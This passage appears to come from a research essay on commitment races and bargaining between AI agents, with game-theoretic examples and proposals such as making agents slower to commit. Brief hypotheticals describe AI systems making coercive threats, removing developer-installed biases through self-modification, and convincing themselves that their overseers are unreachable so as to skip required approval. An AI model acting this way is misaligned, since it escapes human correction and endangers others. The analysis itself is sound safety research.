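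The policy also makes honest disagreement less dangerous. If the proposer believes that $6 is its fair share, the two fail to agree about 17% of the time. If each had bound itself to accept nothing less than what it thought fair, they would never agree. Smaller disagreements lead to failure less often. In the worked example of Kokotajlo's two warring AIs, the second agent demanded a gain of 0.667 where the first thought 0.618 was fair. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the first agent would accept with a probability of 0.618/0.667, or 93%, and the talks would fail 7% of the time.

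In the pie game a clash is worse than getting nothing, so A has to use different odds. Suppose B has committed to 0.8 and A gives way with probability *q*. B gets 0.8*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) on average, which equals the 0.5 it would get from an even split when *q* is 10/13, or about 77%. A therefore has to refuse slightly more than 23% of the time. This lowers A's average payoff from 0.2 to about 0.04, but only if B commits anyway, and the policy is meant to give B no reason to commit.

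The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a similar policy in 1984 and described how it can go wrong. If people can see each other's dispositions, someone who always carries out threats can exploit anyone who gives in whenever giving in is the better option. The best defence is to become someone who always ignores threats. In Parfit's example, a man with a bomb has enslaved the only other person on an island. The captive wins his freedom by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. Then the bomber momentarily forgets this and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The other man ignores the threat, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it in that case. Whether or not he was right, the defence works only if the person making threats takes it into account.

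Kokotajlo agreed with nearly everything Yudkowsky said. An agent that turns down $4 to avoid rewarding an unfair demand is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, so his argument does not apply to it. But he doubted whether the first powerful AI systems would be agents of this kind. He thought most experts today, if asked what rationality is, would describe a standard theory in which an agent makes the best reply to whatever others do. Developers might build such a theory into a system, or the system might pick it up early on, as people pick up ideas from those around them. Because the theory works well in many situations, the system might have little reason to question it. By the time it could adopt something better, it might already be caught up in the commitment race.

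Kokotajlo later gave a reason to be more hopeful. Bullying works if most other agents give in, but it leads to repeated, damaging fights if many of them have defences against exploitation. Evolution and culture have given people such defences, and AI systems may learn some too. An agent that understands commitment races also has a reason to stop being a pure consequentialist. Kokotajlo still ranked the problem among his top priorities.

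Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in principle. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and had got stuck. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one particular game, but Dai did not know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Dai also thought it plausible that agents can do no better than try to win the race as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading along the way. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he does not know how to resolve, and said that he had been describing properties a solution would need. His ultimatum policy therefore shows that rational agents are not bound to reward early commitment, but it is not yet something a designer could implement.

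DiGiovanni makes a different objection. The policy deters unfair demands only if the other agent chooses its demand in response to the policy. But the agent following the policy deliberately chose it without responding to the other agent's demands, to avoid encouraging high ones. It can't rule out with much confidence that the other agent reasoned the same way and locked in a high demand.

In the pie game, suppose some of A's counterparts commit to demanding 0.8 whatever A does, and the rest do so only against agents that always give way. If A always gives way, it gets 0.2 from all of them. If A refuses about 23% of the time, it gets on average about 0.04 from the first group and 0.5 from the second, and does better overall as long as the first group makes up less than 65% of the population. This supports Yudkowsky's position, since the policy can be worth adopting even when most counterparts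 ignore it. But the policy doesn't eliminate conflict. If 30% of A's counterparts are in the first group, about 7% of its encounters end in a fight.

Another participant in the discussion with Yudkowsky suggested that the other player could use the policy against A, by checking what A considers fair and punishing A according to how far that is from its own standard. This would push A to adopt the other player's standard. Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would let the more sophisticated player win in this way. He said he would refuse every offer below $9 from an opponent that tried it, whatever level of sophistication it chose. The participant answered that the player who refuses also loses money, and that the principle that sophistication should earn no reward is itself an idea of fairness, which other agents may not share.

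How well AI systems handle threats may also depend on whom they learn from. Dai pointed out that people often handle threats badly, since many obey threats of hell and governments negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learn from people, or defer to them, might be no better. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Dai was not reassured, because human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and contented enough to work, while a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and then let that AI take over.

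### Would capable agents reason alike?

Agents would have less need to deter each other if each could count on the other to reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky has said that he invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational superintelligences, with common knowledge about each other, would be stuck defecting in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. If both follow the same reasoning, they will either both cooperate or both defect, so each should cooperate. In the pie game, the same reasoning leaves a choice between both committing, for −0.5 each, and both waiting, for 0.5 each.

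Even a modest chance that B will make the same choice as A can be enough reason for A to wait. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *m* that B will mirror its choice, and that B will otherwise wait. A's average payoff is 0.8(1 − *m*) − 0.5*m* if it commits and 0.5 if it waits, so it should wait if *m* is above about 23%.

DiGiovanni doubts that agents can rely on this. First, he argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the wrong model, because its players only have to reach an outcome they both want, whereas bargainers disagree about which of several good outcomes to aim for. This difficulty doesn't show up in the pie game because the players' positions are identical, which makes an even split the obvious choice. When agents value things differently, there may be several divisions that each agent could call fair.

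His other reason is that two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure, by which he means the whole process that takes an agent from its evidence to its choice of program. Two agents might accept the same theory as an ideal but model the situation differently, consider different evidence about the other side important, or take different shortcuts where the ideal calculation is too hard. For example, if one agent treats an encounter as a single high-stakes bargain while the other treats it as the first of many, the same theory can lead them to different demands. In 2026 DiGiovanni added that the agents might have different evidence when they commit.

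Capable agents tend to converge on the best methods for most kinds of problem, so one might expect them to converge on how to bargain too. DiGiovanni replies that the best way to bargain depends on the other party. An agent that has mostly met others who give way will learn to demand a lot, while one that has mostly met stubborn opponents will learn a different strategy. Agents might also have to make high-stakes commitments before they are capable enough to have converged.

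It is unclear whether competition favours agents that treat their own choice as evidence about another's, or as determining it. DiGiovanni argues that an agent that considers only what its acts cause can often get the same benefits by committing in advance. For example, it can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by binding itself to a program that cooperates with exact copies of that program. Some training methods also favour agents of this type. DiGiovanni cites a result by Bell and colleagues (2021) on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize beside it untouched. Under certain assumptions, some forms of reinforcement learning (training by reward) can settle only on taking both the box and the smaller prize.

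In 2026 DiGiovanni suggested that rational agents may fall into several clusters, and that an agent can accurately predict others from their similarity to itself only if they are in the same cluster. The shared-procedure argument is therefore strongest for copies of one model facing similar situations. It is much weaker for systems that different developers trained for different purposes, and conflicts between those systems are the greater worry.

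### Accurate beliefs and equilibrium

Agents that reason differently might still learn what to expect from each other. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs eventually learn to predict each other's play, as long as their initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. Their behaviour then comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Agents with accurate beliefs would at least avoid the worst case in the pie game, in which both commit because each wrongly expects the other to wait.

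Even if capable agents reach equilibrium, they may still fight. In one equilibrium of the pie game, accurate beliefs keep the agents from clashing in every encounter, but they still clash in 9% of them.

DiGiovanni questions whether AI bargainers will reach an equilibrium. An agent that expects a worse deal if it looks first has a reason to lock in its program while still uncertain. He knows of no standard justification for predicting equilibrium that takes this incentive into account. Kalai and Lehrer's players also have many rounds in which to correct their mistakes, but an agent that makes a single irreversible commitment has no later chance to do so.

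Past behaviour might help an agent predict the other side without looking at its program. But Alice has to work out how to extrapolate from what Bob did in other situations. Bob acted then on beliefs about other agents that he has probably revised since. The stakes may have been lower, or there may have been an authority to keep order. Suppose that Alice and Bob have met only where an authority fines aggressive commitments, and each has seen the other commit 5% of the time. If each assumes the same rate in a pie game with no authority, both will commit and they will fight.

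Alice might try to predict Bob by imagining herself in his place. The economist David Pearce objected to this reasoning in 1984 because it assumes that Bob has only one rational choice. If several strategies are reasonable, Alice can make the best reply to the one she expects and find that Bob chose another. Pearce thought this mattered especially in situations with no precedent, such as nuclear war between superpowers.

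DiGiovanni also rejects the claim that equilibrium models describe behaviour well in practice. People routinely depart from them even in games with few possible strategies, and AI agents that can make conditional commitments would have far more to choose from. He prefers to treat another agent's choice as an uncertain fact about the world, like a natural disaster, and then ask what an agent is likely to believe about it.

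These objections make equilibrium a poor assumption, but they don't show that agents' mistakes will lead to conflict. If Alice and Bob each think the other is more likely to commit than it is, both wait and split the pie. Conflict becomes more common only if agents tend to underestimate how likely others are to commit, and DiGiovanni's argument doesn't establish which mistake is more likely.

### Agents that information cannot hurt

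An updateless agent seems to avoid the risk that Bob takes by looking at Alice's program. It does not give in when it learns of a high demand, so it could learn anything and think for as long as it liked without becoming easier to exploit. On this view, superintelligences will be updateless and will have no reason to race to commit.

Martín Soto, who had worked on updatelessness with the decision theorist Abram Demski, disputed this in 2024. An updateless agent does whatever has the highest expected value according to its prior, the beliefs it uses to judge policies. If those beliefs were poor, it will keep to a poor policy however much it learns afterwards. Soto says such an agent has a trapped prior. To protect its bargaining position from new information, it must also ignore information that would have saved it from a mistake.

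One answer is to give the agent a better prior, including the knowledge that the world is complicated and that its first guesses may be wrong. Soto accepts that this helps. But a prior can include only so much, and he expects it to fall well short of what the agent would need to know before committing to anything permanently. He thinks other agents make this problem much worse because they add so much more that the prior would leave out.

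Updateless agents with different priors may also adopt policies that clash. Suppose A's prior assigns an 80% chance that agents like B will give way to a demand of 0.8, and B's prior assigns the same chance to agents like A. Each agent's best policy is then to demand 0.8, and neither changes course when it learns that the other will not give way. DiGiovanni likewise argues that two updateless agents are back in a game of Chicken in which both move at once, since neither lets the other's demand affect its own. He grants that some kinds of updatelessness could prevent clashes that arise only because an agent overlooked a possibility, such as another standard of fairness. He also thinks an agent may have trouble convincing others that it is updateless, because in most situations agents do well by responding to what they learn.

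A commenter on Soto's argument proposed designing agents so that no true information could harm them. In Chicken, such an agent would first try to agree with the other driver on a fair coin toss to decide who swerves. If it found that the other had already committed to driving straight, it would drive straight often enough to make the other regret the commitment. With the payoffs of the pie game, that is slightly more than 23% of the time. This approach extends Yudkowsky's ultimatum policy to Chicken.

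The commenter argued that choosing a decision theory is a strategic move. If Alice follows a theory under which she always swerves once she learns that Bob has committed, Bob does best to adopt one under which he always commits, and to make this obvious. She can instead make it his best reply to go along with what she considers best for both of them, by giving him his highest payoff when he does.

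Soto shared some of this intuition but asked why Alice would want to risk a crash after learning that Bob will drive straight. Her firmness benefits her in cases where it would have stopped Bob from committing, and she now knows that this isn't one of them. Bob might also punish her idea of fairness instead of adopting it. Even trying to agree on a coin toss requires thinking about the other agent, which an agent worried about its bargaining position may want to avoid.

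By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed less than they had seemed to at first. Soto thought that many ways of thinking about other agents might be safe in practice. He considered agreements based on agents' understanding of each other's reasoning to be one of the more likely routes to cooperation, at least when the agents are in direct contact. If both agents start out confident enough that thinking about each other won't backfire, they will do it and coordinate. The two still disagreed about what beliefs early AI systems will start with, and they offered intuitions but no evidence on that question.

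### Making a clash cost less

Agents that can't avoid making incompatible demands might still be able to limit the damage. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes a rule for doing this (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people). Under the rule, two agents that each demand 51% of a pie end up with 47% each. Each agent commits to its demand and to two penalties. It destroys anything the other takes beyond the remaining 49%, and then a further half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%.

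When both demand 51%, the first penalty leaves each with 49%. Each is then two points short of its demand and destroys another point of the other's share, which leaves both with 48%. At three points short, each destroys another half point, and the steps get smaller until both reach 47%. The agents can skip these steps and go straight to the final division.

The same calculation works for other demands. Let *g* be the number of points by which the demands overlap, and *s* the number of points each agent destroys for every point it falls short. Each agent's shortfall *u* is the overlap plus *s* times the other's shortfall. The two shortfalls are equal, so *u* = *g* + *su*, which gives *u* = *g*/(1 − *s*). With *s* = 0.5, each agent ends up short by twice the overlap.

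| Each agent demands | Overlap | Each ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 points | 47% |
| 55% | 10 points | 35% |
| 60% | 20 points | 20% |
| 67% or more | 33 points or more | nothing |

So the rule keeps losses from small disagreements low but does little to reduce losses from large ones. Two agents that each demanded 80% would destroy the whole pie, although that would still be better than the −0.5 each gets from a clash in the pie game.

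Without the second penalty, an agent could demand 70% without risk. If the other agent asked for only 30%, the greedy agent would get 70%. If the other asked for 51%, the greedy agent would still get 49%, as much as it could have got by asking for 49%. With the second penalty, a demand of 70% against one of 51% leaves the greedy agent with 28% and the other with 9%. The penalty makes the high demand risky, but the agent enforcing it also loses a lot.

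Yudkowsky has proposed a related procedure in which both sides lower their demands in steps. Each starts with the division it considers fair, then lists further divisions, each worse for itself than the last and slightly worse for the other side too. They settle where the two lists meet. If the other side loses *s* points for each point an agent gives up, the losses follow the same formula as the graded punishments. An agent that starts from a more self-serving idea of fairness ends up with less, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

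DiGiovanni objects that an agent may refuse to take part in the procedure. For example, a misaligned AI might not greatly mind a fight and might expect its counterpart, an AI that shares human values, to back down. If the misaligned AI joined, its counterpart would know that the worst outcome was ruled out and might demand more, so the misaligned AI would stay out. The counterpart could promise not to raise its demand. But to make the promise credible, it would have to show what it would have demanded if the misaligned AI had stayed out, which is harder to verify than an ordinary commitment.

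The case for graded punishments originally rested on the claim that agents have no need to hurry. The argument was about superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that bargain by simulating one another. Such an agent must choose its commitment before it simulates the other, but it can delay the simulation for as long as it likes. With plenty of time to think, superintelligences would guess each other's demands well, so any overlap between those demands would be small.

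On 13 April 2025 the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, worrying that an agent might accidentally imagine the other too accurately while still deciding what to commit to. Three days later they reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent that had committed to standing firm could gain by adding an exception for opponents that had bound themselves to an ultimatum before they could have known about the exception. Yielding to those opponents would avoid a damaging clash, and the exception could not have encouraged their ultimatums. But if agents generally made this exception, an opponent that rashly bound itself without thinking this through would benefit, and the commitment race would resume.

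The author reported this flaw in reply to a commenter, who had argued that refusing an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become immovable. The commenter reasoned that if agents often gained by making themselves immovable, others would come to suspect every immovable opponent and refuse to yield, which would remove the gain. The author thought this might explain why races would end fairly better than their own account did, but was now less sure that races would end fairly at all. The author still defended the narrower claim that graded punishments can keep a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

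## The case for making agents slower to commit

Yudkowsky's odds of refusal and the graded punishments both govern what an agent does once somebody has committed. Another proposal is to make agents slower to commit in the first place. Developers would bias an agent's reasoning so that it needs, for example, better evidence, longer thought or somebody's approval before it binds itself to a demand or a threat. The bias applies only to binding acts, so a cautious agent can still ask for 0.8 of the pie, argue for it and reject a bad offer, provided it stays free to change its mind.

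An agent can also commit too hastily to a concession, so caution about committing differs from willingness to concede. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice is playing the ultimatum game and worries about fighting Bob too often, so she binds herself to accept any offer above 20%. She has not yet thought of Yudkowsky's policy, which she would have preferred. Once Bob learns of her commitment, he has no reason to offer her much more than 20%. A bias against binding herself would have strengthened her position.

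### What the proponents have in mind

Jesse Clifton makes this proposal in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2022. He traces costly conflict between rational agents to three main causes: hidden information about strength or willingness to fight, an inability to make binding promises of peace, and miscoordination. His central example of miscoordination is incompatible commitments. Advanced AI systems might reveal hidden information by letting others inspect copies of them, and make binding promises by building a successor whose goal is to honour a treaty. Neither method prevents incompatible commitments, because agents will sometimes have to commit without knowing what others have committed to. A greater ability to commit could even make clashes more likely. Clifton therefore suggests building systems that "reason in more cautious ways about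 commitment", along with measures to limit the damage when commitments clash.

The most direct reading of that phrase is that agents should set a higher bar for irreversible acts. An agent weighs a binding demand as it would any other act, but makes the demand only if the case for it is clearly favourable. Clifton does not say how high the bar should be.

Caution can also mean deliberating longer before making any commitment. Clifton hopes that early teams of people and AI systems will start out in a "basin of attraction of good bargaining", where their initial approach is good enough that they can improve it through further thought without making a catastrophic commitment along the way. They would not need to have solved the theory of bargaining first.

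The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda emphasises the search for less rigid alternatives. It plans tests to detect models that endorse irreversible commitments without considering more robust options. A model also fails if it neglects to look into such options before a high-stakes decision "despite having clear reason to do so and adequate time and tools", so an agent that had no time would pass. The tests for rigid commitments include cases in which the user asked for the commitment, so a model could fail by doing what its user wanted.

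Finally, an agent can consult the people who oversee it. Clifton proposes an "overseer's manual" on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage in an AI and which to discourage. Early in development, overseers might prevent some kinds altogether.

Lukas Finnveden shares the worry behind a bias against committing, though he does not propose one. In the governance part of Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a series of research suggestions for the arrival of advanced AI, he points out that AI might give people new ways to commit, such as programming a system to follow through on a threat and then handing control to it. He summarises the main advice of traditional game theory as "try hard to commit to something crazy before your opponent", and does not want people to make future decisions that way.

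Finnveden instead asks for norms that would produce a good society if everyone followed them, be worth following if everyone else did, and not break down if people settled on slightly different versions. His example is a norm against doing something specifically because someone else doesn't want it, and he asks whether this would condemn sanctions or criminal justice.

A norm of waiting fails his second test in the pie game, because an agent that breaks the norm while everyone else waits gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. For the norm to hold, something has to offset that gain, and a bias in the agent's own reasoning might do so.

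### A felt cost of committing

Suppose that each agent in the pie game subtracts a penalty *k* from the value of committing when it compares its options. The penalty affects the agent's choice but not what the agent receives. If the other agent commits with probability *p*, committing yields an average of 0.3 − *p* more than waiting. The penalty reduces this margin to 0.3 − *k* − *p* in the agent's comparison, so the agent commits only if *p* is below 0.3 − *k*.

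If both agents have the same bias, neither has a reason to change its behaviour when each commits with probability 0.3 − *k*. Both commit, and so fight, in (0.3 − *k*)² of their encounters. A fight leaves each agent 1 worse off than an even split, while a commitment by only one agent only moves pie from one to the other. Each therefore averages 0.5 − (0.3 − *k*)².

| Felt cost *k* | Each agent commits | They fight | Average payoff for each |
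|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% of the time | 9% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 4% | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 1% | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | never | 0% | 0.50 |

A bias of 0.2 makes each agent a third as likely to commit. Since a fight requires both agents to commit, this prevents eight out of nine fights. Even if the discomfort of committing counted as a real loss to the agent, the average payoff at *k* = 0.2 would be 0.47, still well above 0.41.

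The calculation is an illustration that uses the pie game's invented payoffs, and none of the proponents gives a value for *k*. It assumes that both agents have the same bias and that each knows how often the other commits. The case of a cautious agent facing an incautious one needs separate treatment.

The bias makes clashes rarer but does little about some kinds of bullying. If B is certain that A will commit, B still waits and A still takes 0.8, for any *k* below 0.3.

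DiGiovanni would reject the assumption that the agents know how often the other commits, since he doubts they will reach an equilibrium. But the benefit does not depend on perfect knowledge. Suppose each agent's estimate of *p* is off by up to ten percentage points in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely and the two agents' errors independent. Adding the bias with *k* = 0.2 then reduces how often each agent commits from 33% to 17% of encounters, and how often they fight from 11% to 3%.

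Larger shared errors are more dangerous. If two agents with *k* = 0.2 each think the other is only 5% likely to commit, both will commit. Agents are also more likely to make such low estimates when they know their rival is cautious. Each might then commit despite its own caution because it expects the other to hold back.

The bias against committing has to grow with the stakes. If the pie were ten times as large and a fight ten times as bad, a bias equivalent to a loss of 0.2 would lower the maximum acceptable chance of a clash only from 30% to 28%. A fixed bias therefore has the least effect when a mistake would do the most harm. A fixed probability limit, such as committing only if the chance of a clash is below 10%, does not weaken as the stakes rise.

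A commenter on Kokotajlo's original argument thought agents would be reluctant to commit even if developers did nothing to make them so. The commenter argued that committing gives up future options, and that people are wary of serious commitments even though they can break them, so an agent that could enforce its own commitments should be far more hesitant. Kokotajlo replied that he had already allowed for this, and that each agent in a race still gains by committing earlier than would be best for the group.

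The pie game supports Kokotajlo. An agent that commits loses flexibility, and a prudent agent will already take that into account, but most of the harm in a commitment race falls on the other agent. If A counted B's average loss of 0.3 + *p* as its own, it would never gain by committing. A felt aversion to committing stands in for this harm to the other agent, which a self-interested agent ignores.

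### Thinking longer, but not about everything

More deliberation can improve an agent's estimate of what the other side will do, while a higher bar for committing changes how the agent acts on that estimate. In the earlier example, both agents committed because each put the chance that the other would commit at 20%. With more thought, each might have noticed that the other was probably making the same calculation.

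But thinking about the other side can itself harm an agent, because it may count as the kind of looking for which Alice penalises Bob. Kokotajlo describes the trade-off for an agent built around a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner that becomes more confident about logical and mathematical facts the longer it computes. If the agent lets the inductor run for a long time before choosing its commitments, it will learn how other agents behave, and any agent that predicted this can exploit it. If it stops early and modifies itself, the modification may be stupid.

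Kokotajlo suggests that an agent first make a small, cautious change to itself so that it keeps thinking but puts off the dangerous subject of what exploitative or hostile agents might do. It returns to that subject only after it has studied commitment races and cooperation in general and has adopted a bargaining strategy with good properties. Human designers can also postpone the choice of strategy by leaving it to later systems instead of hard-coding one. Kokotajlo thinks that things may mostly work out if agents are smart enough to take these precautions before they learn too much about each other.

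Resolving not to think about rivals is itself an early commitment, but it is much safer than committing to a demand for 0.8, because it cannot conflict with another agent's identical resolution and the agent can drop it later. While the resolution lasts, however, the agent has no good estimate of *p* and may not learn that a rival has already locked in a demand. An agent that stops thinking about its rivals should therefore also stop committing itself to demands against them.

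In the cooperative AI part of *Project Ideas*, Finnveden raises the same issue for human knowledge. Rapid progress in AI could quickly expand what people know about distant civilisations, and he thinks it could be wise to work out beforehand which information is safe to learn immediately and which calls for precautions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) also considers instructing AI systems not to reason about distant superintelligences at all.

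Such restrictions are easier to imagine for distant civilisations than for ordinary rivals. A system that negotiates with other companies' systems every day can't do its job without thinking about what they will do. It could still avoid searching for their final demands before it has settled its own approach, but useful knowledge would be hard to separate from harmful knowledge in advance.

### What counts as a mistake

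Agents that spend longer thinking before they commit also need an aim for that thinking. In 2025, DiGiovanni examined the policy of ensuring that AI systems become wiser before they do anything irreversible in unfamiliar territory. He thinks the policy sounds good but doesn't settle the prior question of what would make such a decision a catastrophic mistake. The answer depends on views about what makes a belief rational, how to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of, which decision theory is correct, and what to do when unsure about these matters. Capable agents won't necessarily converge on the views people would endorse after reflection.

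Observers who agree on the facts of the pie game can still disagree about whether the updateless agent, A, made a mistake. A refuses B's demand because refusing looked like the better policy beforehand, and both end up with −0.5. One observer thinks A made a mistake, because it could have taken 0.2 after seeing B's commitment, while another thinks A followed a good policy and was unlucky. An instruction to deliberate until the risk of a catastrophic mistake is low doesn't specify which of these views A should adopt.

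DiGiovanni warns of "garbage in, garbage out" if people leave these questions to AI systems wiser than themselves, because the first systems to receive the task will bring their own initial attitudes to it and pass the results on to their successors. Developers can't easily check those attitudes. A system might not aim to take power from humans, and might perform very well wherever people can verify its answers, yet approach questions without verifiable answers in a way its developers would reject. DiGiovanni leaves open how much of the work people should do before handing it over.

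A commitment can be rash even when its purpose is to leave room for learning. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI binds itself to do whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the outset. But it defines that version as one that keeps its current list of hypotheses, rules for assigning initial probabilities and picture of what exists. When it later stops believing that rational thought consists of assigning probabilities and updating them on evidence, it is still bound to a standard it no longer accepts.

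DiGiovanni draws most of his examples from acausal trade because, he explains, it is the kind of high-stakes interaction he knows best. Foundational disagreements probably matter less when two systems negotiate over an ordinary contract. There an agent can ask whether the other side may have made a conflicting commitment, and whether a less rigid promise would work as well, without first settling which decision theory is right. Both sides also consider a clash that leaves each with −0.5 bad, so an agent can try to avoid such clashes before it has resolved the harder cases.

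### Asking the overseers

Consultation seems to be a simple way to avoid these difficulties. An intent-aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what its overseers want, should check with them before it takes any irreversible step. The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that such a system would start a conflict its overseers do not endorse only if it lacked some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstood what they want, and consultation also failed to catch the problem. Overseers endorse a conflict in this sense if they would have accepted it on reflection when they deployed the system, so hurried approval might not count.

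An AI may have too little time to consult its overseers. Suppose that a rival has a 1% chance of locking in its demand on any given day, and that the overseers take a week to reply. The rival then has about a 7% chance of committing before they do, which is a modest risk to accept for a second opinion. If the rival has a 1% chance of locking in every minute and the overseers take an hour, the chance is about 45%. Consultation therefore suits negotiations that move at a human pace. For faster ones, overseers have to give their guidance beforehand, as Clifton's manual would, and choose what the AI should do when the guidance doesn't cover the case. In the pie game, waiting is the safer default, because its payoff is never below 0.2, while committing can yield −0.5.

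The overseers may also be out of reach, and then a rule that requires their approval can do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, to protect against misalignment. A war between AI systems then wipes out humanity. The surviving AI could still benefit from a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what it originally valued, but nobody is left to approve one. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible. The Center considers the added risk of misalignment minimal, which seems right only if the AI cannot easily persuade itself that the humans are unreachable.

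The example shows a weakness in any general reluctance to commit, since some commitments make conflict less harmful. The agenda warns that attempts to prevent hasty commitments might excessively delay good ones. Partly for this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on narrow, unambiguous failures of reasoning and does not try to change how models bargain in general. A bias against threats but not safeguards would avoid some of this delay, but the agent or its overseers would have to tell the two apart.

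Even when overseers are available, they can give bad advice. If they accept the AI's estimate that a rival is 20% likely to commit, they will make the same calculation as the AI and approve the demand. DiGiovanni worries that people may make poor decisions about commitment races and lock them into early systems. At a minimum, he would instruct intent-aligned systems to be cautious about difficult problems in decision theory when they think they must act without consulting anyone. He adds that consultation helps only if the humans understand the subject, so a manual for overseers would have to provide that understanding.

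Even well-informed overseers may want to race. In the pie game, an overseer who cares only about A's payoff should approve A's commitment whenever *p* is below 0.3. Consulting overseers can correct an AI's errors, but it doesn't remove an incentive that they share. Humans were in control during the Cuban missile crisis, yet Finnveden recalls that President Kennedy put the risk of escalation to war at "between 1 in 3 and even".

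### Would a rash agent be powerful enough to matter?

This caution would be unnecessary if any agent rash enough to race were too foolish to do much damage. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but would not assume it. It is somewhat plausible for the crudest kind of rashness. A system that committed to the first demand it thought of would do so in small matters as well as large ones, so its developers would probably notice and correct it before it had much power.

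A system can be prudent in most of its work and still handle commitments badly. DiGiovanni points out that a system may be good at solving single-agent problems, or at getting groups to cooperate towards a shared goal, without being good at commitment races. It might manage a large company well without ever facing a rival that could bind itself irrevocably. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise finds it unclear whether ordinary progress in AI will lead systems to reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

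The order in which AI systems gain abilities also matters. Clifton suggests that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design successors, examine an opponent's inner workings or reflect on their own thinking well enough to foresee a conflict. Strategic pressure might make this gap more dangerous, because building a more transparent successor takes time, and a system that stopped to do so might fall critically behind its rivals. These are reasons to think a system could be both powerful and rash, but they do not establish how likely that is.

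A selfish agent in the pie game can race without being foolish, because it can correctly judge that committing is in its interest. A felt aversion to committing works by overriding that judgement. A capable agent might therefore notice that this bias sometimes lowers its own payoff and, if it can modify itself, try to remove it. It would have more reason to keep the bias if it cared about the other side's losses, or if it treated removing the bias as an irreversible step that needs as much care as any other.

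Some agents would fight without ever choosing to commit, so making them more cautious about committing would not help. Clifton describes an unforgiving agent that would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferred settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments. To prevent this kind of conflict, developers would have to change what the agents want.

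The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that broad changes, such as making a system less spiteful, are more likely to survive in a misaligned AI than finer changes to how it reasons about commitments. Caution about committing is therefore more promising for systems that already try to do what their overseers want than for misaligned ones.

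## Commitments that can be delayed or revised

Even a cautious agent may have to commit before it has finished thinking, such as when a rival is about to lock in a demand. It can still be cautious by making a commitment that it can revise or withdraw under certain conditions. Under a proposal called open-minded updatelessness, an agent stays committed but reconsiders its policy when it thinks of something it had overlooked. The Boomerang protocol instead imposes a waiting period on every commitment, during which the agent can still withdraw it.

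### Possibilities an agent has never thought of

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) starts from the difference between uncertainty and unawareness. An agent is uncertain about a possibility if it has considered it but doesn't know whether it is true, and unaware of a possibility if it has never conceived of it. For example, a player who discovers a crucial rule halfway through a board game was unaware of that rule until then.

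Ordinary updating can't handle this kind of discovery, because it only moves probability between possibilities the agent already has in mind. If Alice is certain that Bob will demand either half the pie or 80% of it, no evidence can make her assign probability to a third plan she has never imagined. She has to form a new set of beliefs that includes it.

An agent that commits earlier is likely to have missed more of the relevant possibilities. For example, an AI might commit without having thought of its counterpart's idea of fairness. The two warring AIs in Kokotajlo's story both made this mistake when they committed to punishing bullies.

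An updateless agent can respond to such a discovery in two ways. If it is closed-minded, it ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. This is consistent, but it leaves the agent with a plan made in ignorance, much like Soto's agent with a trapped prior. The plan may even stop making sense if the agent discovers a rule that forbids the action it had planned.

An open-minded agent revises its prior instead. It uses its present understanding to decide what probability it should have given the new possibility at the outset. It then works out which policy would have been best under that revised prior, considering only policies consistent with what it has already done, and follows that policy from then on. It remains updateless in that it doesn't count the event that alerted it to the possibility as evidence that the possibility is true.

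### Chicken against a crazy opponent

Macé and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first, knowing exactly how Alice would respond to each of its moves. A normal predictor swerves if she would drive straight whatever it does, and drives straight if she would swerve on seeing it drive straight. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If all predictors are normal, her best policy is to always drive straight.

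A "crazy" predictor drives straight whatever Alice's policy is. Let *c* be the prior probability that she is facing one. The table gives her payoffs from two policies for when she sees the predictor drive straight. Under both policies, she drives straight if the predictor swerves.

| Alice's policy on seeing the predictor drive straight | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
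| Drive straight too | 0 | −10 | −10*c* |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy if *c* is above 1/10.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and has a policy of always driving straight. She expects the predictor to swerve, and it first occurs to her that it might be crazy when it drives straight. If she is closed-minded, she keeps driving straight and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what *c* should have been at the outset. If she decides the two types were equally likely, driving straight would have averaged −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

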